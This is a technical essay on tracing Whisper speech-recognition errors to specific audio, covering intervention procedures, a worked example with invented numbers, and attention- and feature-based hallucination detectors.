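The hardest errors to classify are those that look local because the encoder has brought context into the word's own frames. To study them, the researchers behind *Beyond Transcription* generated 700 sentences that each contain an unexpected word, such as "white lice" where "white rice" would fit better. Whisper large-v3 wrote the expected word in 153 of them. The researchers then mixed white noise into one component at a time:

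ã = (1 − α) · a + α · a_noise,

where a is the component's normal output, a_noise is its output when the input is white noise, and α sets the strength. Changes to encoder components restored the spoken word in 130 of the 153 sentences, and changes to decoder components did so in 126. Together they restored 136, so at least 120 sentences could be corrected from either side.

The researchers conclude that the bias towards the expected word begins in the encoder. The result shows that the encoder contributes to the bias, but not that the bias starts there, since most of the errors also disappear after a change to the decoder. The researchers also tried changing many components for each sentence. If "lice" and "rice" were almost equally likely, some of those changes would restore the right word by chance. It would be useful to compare how often the same search introduces errors into the 547 sentences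 that Whisper got right.

They also trained simple classifiers to tell categories of words apart, such as fruits and clothing, from the encoder's vectors. Average accuracy reached 85.6% in the last layer, compared with 50% for guessing. The encoder therefore represents something related to meaning. But this test used individual terms, so it doesn't show that the meaning of one word changes the frames of another.

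If the encoder encodes "rice" in the frames where the speaker said "lice", removing those frames will remove the error. We might then attribute the error to the sound at that point, even though the speaker said the word clearly and the rest of the sentence caused the mistake. A procedure for tracing errors has to distinguish the frames that carry an error from the audio that caused it.

### A procedure

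No one seems to have published a complete test of this kind for Whisper, but the parts exist. The first step is to decode the same file again with the same settings and no randomness. If the error goes away, or depends on the beam size or a limit on repetition, searching the audio may be pointless.

The next step is to find the word's frames. Timestamps from Whisper's cross-attention are too unreliable for this, so a separate aligner is better. Aligners have biases too. In a study of word boundaries, Zolkepli found that one widely used aligner typically starts words 33 ms late and ends them 26 ms early on clean speech. Silencing only the aligned span would therefore leave about 59 ms of the word in place. Compression can also shift the audio. Zolkepli measured a constant delay of 138 ms, about seven frames, in telephone-quality MP3 files, so the alignment and the test should use the same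 decoded copy of the recording.

To measure the effect of each change, compare the wrong word with the correct one:

m = log p(wrong word | earlier text, audio) − log p(correct word | earlier text, audio).

For a word of several tokens, add up their log probabilities. A positive m means that Whisper prefers the wrong word. The earlier text stays exactly as Whisper wrote it, so a change in m can't come from a change in the preceding words. If a completely clean recording is available, the share of the error that a change repairs is

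R = ( m(faulty) − m(changed) ) / ( m(faulty) − m(clean) ).

R is 0 if the change does nothing and 1 if it helps as much as cleaning the entire recording.

The next step is to silence the word's audio, run the encoder again and calculate m. It helps to silence whole words, because *On the reliability of feature attribution methods for speech classification* (Shen, Mohebbi and colleagues, 2025) found that standard ways of scoring the importance of audio were generally unreliable, except when they changed whole words in tasks that depend on words. The paper tested classification tasks, so the finding may not fully apply to transcription.

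It helps to look at the two probabilities separately as well as at m. If the wrong word stays just as likely without its sound, it probably came from the text or from other audio. If it becomes unlikely, the decoder depended on some sound there, but that would be true of most words, right or wrong.

The choice of filler also affects the result. When Barański and colleagues added silence to speech, they detected hallucinations for 17.1% of the files, and about two-thirds of those contained stock phrases. With other non-speech sounds, the rate was 21.1%, and four-fifths of those involved loops. We should therefore repeat the test with both silence and noise.

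Replacing the faulty sound with clean sound is more informative than silencing it. This requires a second recording that lines up exactly, for example from another microphone. For research, one can take a clean recording and add noise to it. There are two ways to make the replacement:

- Put the clean audio into the faulty recording and run the encoder again. This tests whether the sound at that point caused the error.
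- Run the encoder on both complete recordings and copy the word's frames from the clean output into the faulty output. This tests whether those frames carry the error, wherever it came from.

The next step is to restore the original audio and correct the earlier text instead. The last step is to replace a distant span of the same length as a control. If the faulty recording is already clean there, the swap changes almost nothing, so it's better to silence the distant span or choose one that is also noisy.

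| Clean audio at the word | Clean frames at the word | Corrected earlier text | Clean audio far away | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrects it | Corrects it | No effect | No effect | The sound at the word caused the error |
| No effect | Corrects it | No effect | One particular span corrects it | The encoder brought distant sound into the word's frames |
| No effect | No effect | No effect | One particular span corrects it | The decoder read the distant frames directly |
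| No effect | No effect | Corrects it | No effect | The word inherited an earlier error |
| No effect | No effect | No effect | No effect | The cause is spread over the clip or lies in the decoding |
| Corrects it | Corrects it | Corrects it | Almost any span corrects it | The two words were nearly tied |

A transcription error will often have no single cause. It can depend on both unclear sound and misleading text, so that correcting either one is enough to fix it.

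### A worked example with two margins

Suppose a speaker orders "fifteen" boxes and Whisper writes "fifty". There is traffic noise throughout the recording, and a second microphone captured a clean copy. The word lasts from 12.40 to 12.75 seconds. Since 12.40 × 50 = 620 and 12.75 × 50 = 637.5, it covers frames 620 to 637. (Rounding up, as Mohebbi and colleagues do, would add frame 638.)

No one has published a measurement of Whisper's effective context, so we could replace two seconds of audio on each side, the figure Meng and colleagues found for HuBERT. We could instead replace 0.2 seconds, the ten-frame window that was enough for most attention heads in Whisper tiny. This covers typical alignment errors, but it reflects the context used by only one layer.

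With a 0.2-second margin, we replace the audio from 12.20 to 12.95 seconds, and with a 2-second margin, we replace it from 10.40 to 14.75 seconds. The numbers below are invented, with m = 2.0 for the faulty recording and m = −3.0 for the clean one, so R = (2.0 − m) / 5.

| What we change | m | R | Preferred word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.0 | 0% | fifty |
| Clean audio, word only | 1.0 | 20% | fifty |
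| Clean audio, 0.2 s margin | 0.5 | 30% | fifty |
| Clean audio, 2 s margin | −2.5 | 90% | fifteen |
| Clean audio in the 2 s margin, but not from 12.20 to 12.95 s | −0.5 | 50% | fifteen |
| Clean encoder frames 610–647 | −2.2 | 84% | fifteen |
| Corrected earlier text | 1.9 | 2% | fifty |
| Clean audio far away, 0.75 s | 1.9 | 2% | fifty |
| Clean audio far away, 4.35 s | 1.8 | 4% | fifty |

The choice of margin can change the conclusion even when the measurements are correct. Someone who used only the 0.2-second margin would conclude that the sound of the word was a minor cause and look elsewhere for the other causes, while someone who used the 2-second margin would call the error local and blame the noise around second 12.

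The other rows explain the disagreement. Clean audio in the outer part of the margin corrects the word even when the word itself stays noisy. Suppose the speaker adds "one five" at 13.8 seconds to avoid confusion. In the clean recording, the encoder would carry that information back to the frames for "fifteen". This would explain why encoder frames 610–647 from the clean recording correct the error, while clean audio over the same span does not. Replacing the audio half a second at a time would locate the "one five".

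With a wide margin, a correction is easier to find but less informative. The 4.35-second span would hold about 12 words of the average length in Mohebbi and colleagues' French recordings. It would cover nearly all of a five-second clip, so calling the error local would mean very little. It would make more sense to increase the margin step by step, plot R, and report the smallest margin that repairs most of the error. The control has to grow with the margin, since replacing more audio is more likely to change the result by accident.

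### When attention moves backwards

Running this procedure on every word would be slow. A quick check of the decoder's attention can identify some errors for which the timestamp is a poor starting point. Lee and colleagues developed such a check for NPUsper, their phone software. They noticed that attention normally moves forwards through the audio as the decoder generates text, but jumps back when the decoder hallucinates.

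Let a_i(f) be the cross-attention that token i puts on frame f, averaged over all the heads in the last decoder layer. The rule compares it with the attention of the previous content token, p(i), ignoring punctuation and pieces of words:

δ_i(f) = a_i(f) − a_p(i)(f).

Two filters smooth this difference. The frame where it is highest, f⁺, is where attention has newly gathered, and the frame where it is lowest, f⁻, is where attention has left. The token counts as ungrounded if

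f⁺ < f⁻.

If attention moves from frame 620 to frame 640, then f⁻ = 620 and f⁺ = 640, and the token passes. If it moves from frame 620 back to frame 310, the token fails and the decoder stops. The rule needs no threshold for how far attention moved.

Lee and colleagues tested the rule on the 250 unpadded clips on which Whisper base had often hallucinated.

| Version of the rule | Clips with hallucinations | Clips with a backward move detected | Unwanted detections, as a share of all detections |
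|---|---|---|---|
| No detection | 34.4% | – | – |
| Basic comparison | 4.4% | 70.8% | 75.7% |
| With both filters | 1.2% | 51.6% | 67.4% |
| Also ignoring punctuation | 0.0% | 39.6% | 19.2% |
| Also ignoring pieces of words | 0.0% | 36.4% | 9.9% |

The last version detected a backward move in 91 clips, and about nine of those detections were unwanted. In NPUsper, an unwanted stop does little harm because the software keeps the remaining audio for the next round.

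The 0% is probably optimistic, since the researchers seem to have chosen the filter settings on the same 250 clips. Those settings, unchanged, reduced hallucinations from 24.0% to 2.0% of clips for the small model and from 36.4% to 6.8% for the medium model. These results better indicate how well the rule works on a model it was not tuned for.

A backward move suggests that the decoder has lost its position in the audio, but it doesn't identify the sound that caused this. The rule would also miss an ordinary mishearing, such as "fifty" for "fifteen", because attention can still move forwards normally. And it might flag a correct word, for example if the decoder attends to a later, clearer repeat of a distorted word and then returns to the sentence. The rule can help to sort errors, but a word that passes it still needs testing.

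### Detecting hallucinations from features

Sparse autoencoder features can also signal a hallucination, in this case before the decoder produces any text. Aparin and colleagues used them to predict which recordings without speech would get past Whisper's own filter, which suppresses a segment if Whisper gives "no speech" a high probability and has low confidence in the text. They counted everything that got through as a hallucination.

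They trained a simple classifier on each feature's average strength. For large-v3, its AUC averaged 0.80 across the encoder's layers, meaning it would rank a random clip on which the model hallucinates above a random clip on which it doesn't 80% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The ordinary encoder vectors gave 0.77. For small, the features gave 0.74 and the ordinary vectors 0.76. Performance levelled off with 50–100 features, so a small part of the dictionary holds most of the useful information.

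To test whether the features affect the output, the researchers changed the strongest predictors:

z′ = z + α · s ∘ z̄,

where z lists the feature values, z̄ their usual values, and α the strength of the change. The entries of s are −1 for features that predict hallucination, +1 for features that predict its absence, and 0 for all others. In small, changing 25 features in the last layer reduced the hallucination rate from 72.63% to 14.11%. In large-v3, changing ten features in each of two layers reduced it from 86.88% to 27.33%.

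However, large-v3's WER on clean audiobooks rose from 2.11% to 3.70%, and its character error rate on a Chinese test set rose from 9.29% to 59.92%. Some of the increase on Chinese comes from the autoencoder itself, which was probably not trained on Chinese speech. The results are evidence that the encoder's output helps determine whether Whisper hallucinates, but such a broad change could also suppress text for other reasons.

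The averaging removes the timing, so this method can flag a clip but not a moment. For the classifier that uses ordinary vectors, we could get the timing back. Its score is linear and uses a plain average over the T frames, so

w · ( (1/T) Σ h(t) ) + b = (1/T) Σ ( w · h(t) + b ).

Here w and b are the classifier's learned weights, and h(t) is the vector at frame t. Each frame therefore has its own score, and plotting the scores would show which frames raised the total. But a high score at frame 620 would only show which frame the warning came from. The audio that caused it could be several seconds away, and we would have to change the audio to find out.

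Detectors based on the decoder have a similar problem. Jasiński, Barański and colleagues (2026), in *From Text Metrics to Model Internals*, trained one on recorded earnings calls and reached an AUC of 87.6% in cross-validation. In simpler tests, averaging the decoder's vectors over the whole transcript worked better than taking their highest values. They interpret this as a shift throughout decoding rather than a brief spike. That fits the idea that many hallucinations can't be traced to a single moment, but the detector classifies whole clips, so its results can't show whether this is true of individual words.

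They also found that all three of their detection methods missed 12% of the hallucinations. These were almost all short words, such as "was" or "the", that Whisper had inserted. Although these errors were the hardest to detect, they may be among the easiest to trace, because a breath or a click could have triggered some of them.

### Does a local encoder make errors attributable?

The best argument that temporal locality helps trace a transcription error to a moment of audio is that the frames carrying the error would coincide with the audio that caused it. Copying clean frames into the encoder's output would then be as informative as replacing the sound. Locality would also limit the search to the text the decoder had already written and the audio near the frames it used.

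Several results suggest that many ordinary mistakes can be traced to a moment of audio. Silencing a word mostly affects that word, replacing half a second of encoder output removed only a few neighbouring words in EllenaR's test, and many cut-off words were transcribed correctly once the rest of the sound arrived. Distant audio can still have some influence, as long as it rarely decides between two words.

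Even if the encoder's representations are local, an error may be impossible to trace to a moment of audio, because the decoder can still read any frame, choose the wrong language, continue from its own mistakes or get stuck in a loop. An error can also be traceable when the encoder isn't local. If one distant sound causes the error, replacing that sound will correct it and replacing others will not. The error can then be traced to that sound, even though the encoder carried its effect across several seconds.

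Much of the evidence for locality also comes from clear speech and correctly transcribed words. Flynn and Ragni's results with distorted words show that locality may not hold for the unclear words that Whisper is most likely to get wrong.

No one has traced a representative sample of Whisper's errors, so how often this matters is unknown. Loops may be a small share of errors in real speech. In the earnings calls that Jasiński and colleagues used, Whisper large-v3 hallucinated in 858 of 3,611 clips, but only 18 of those contained loops. *HALAS* (2026), the dataset behind those figures, marks the invented text in each transcript. Running the procedure on those passages, and on ordinary mishearings from the same calls, would show what share of errors can be traced to a moment of audio and how far that moment usually is from the wrong word.
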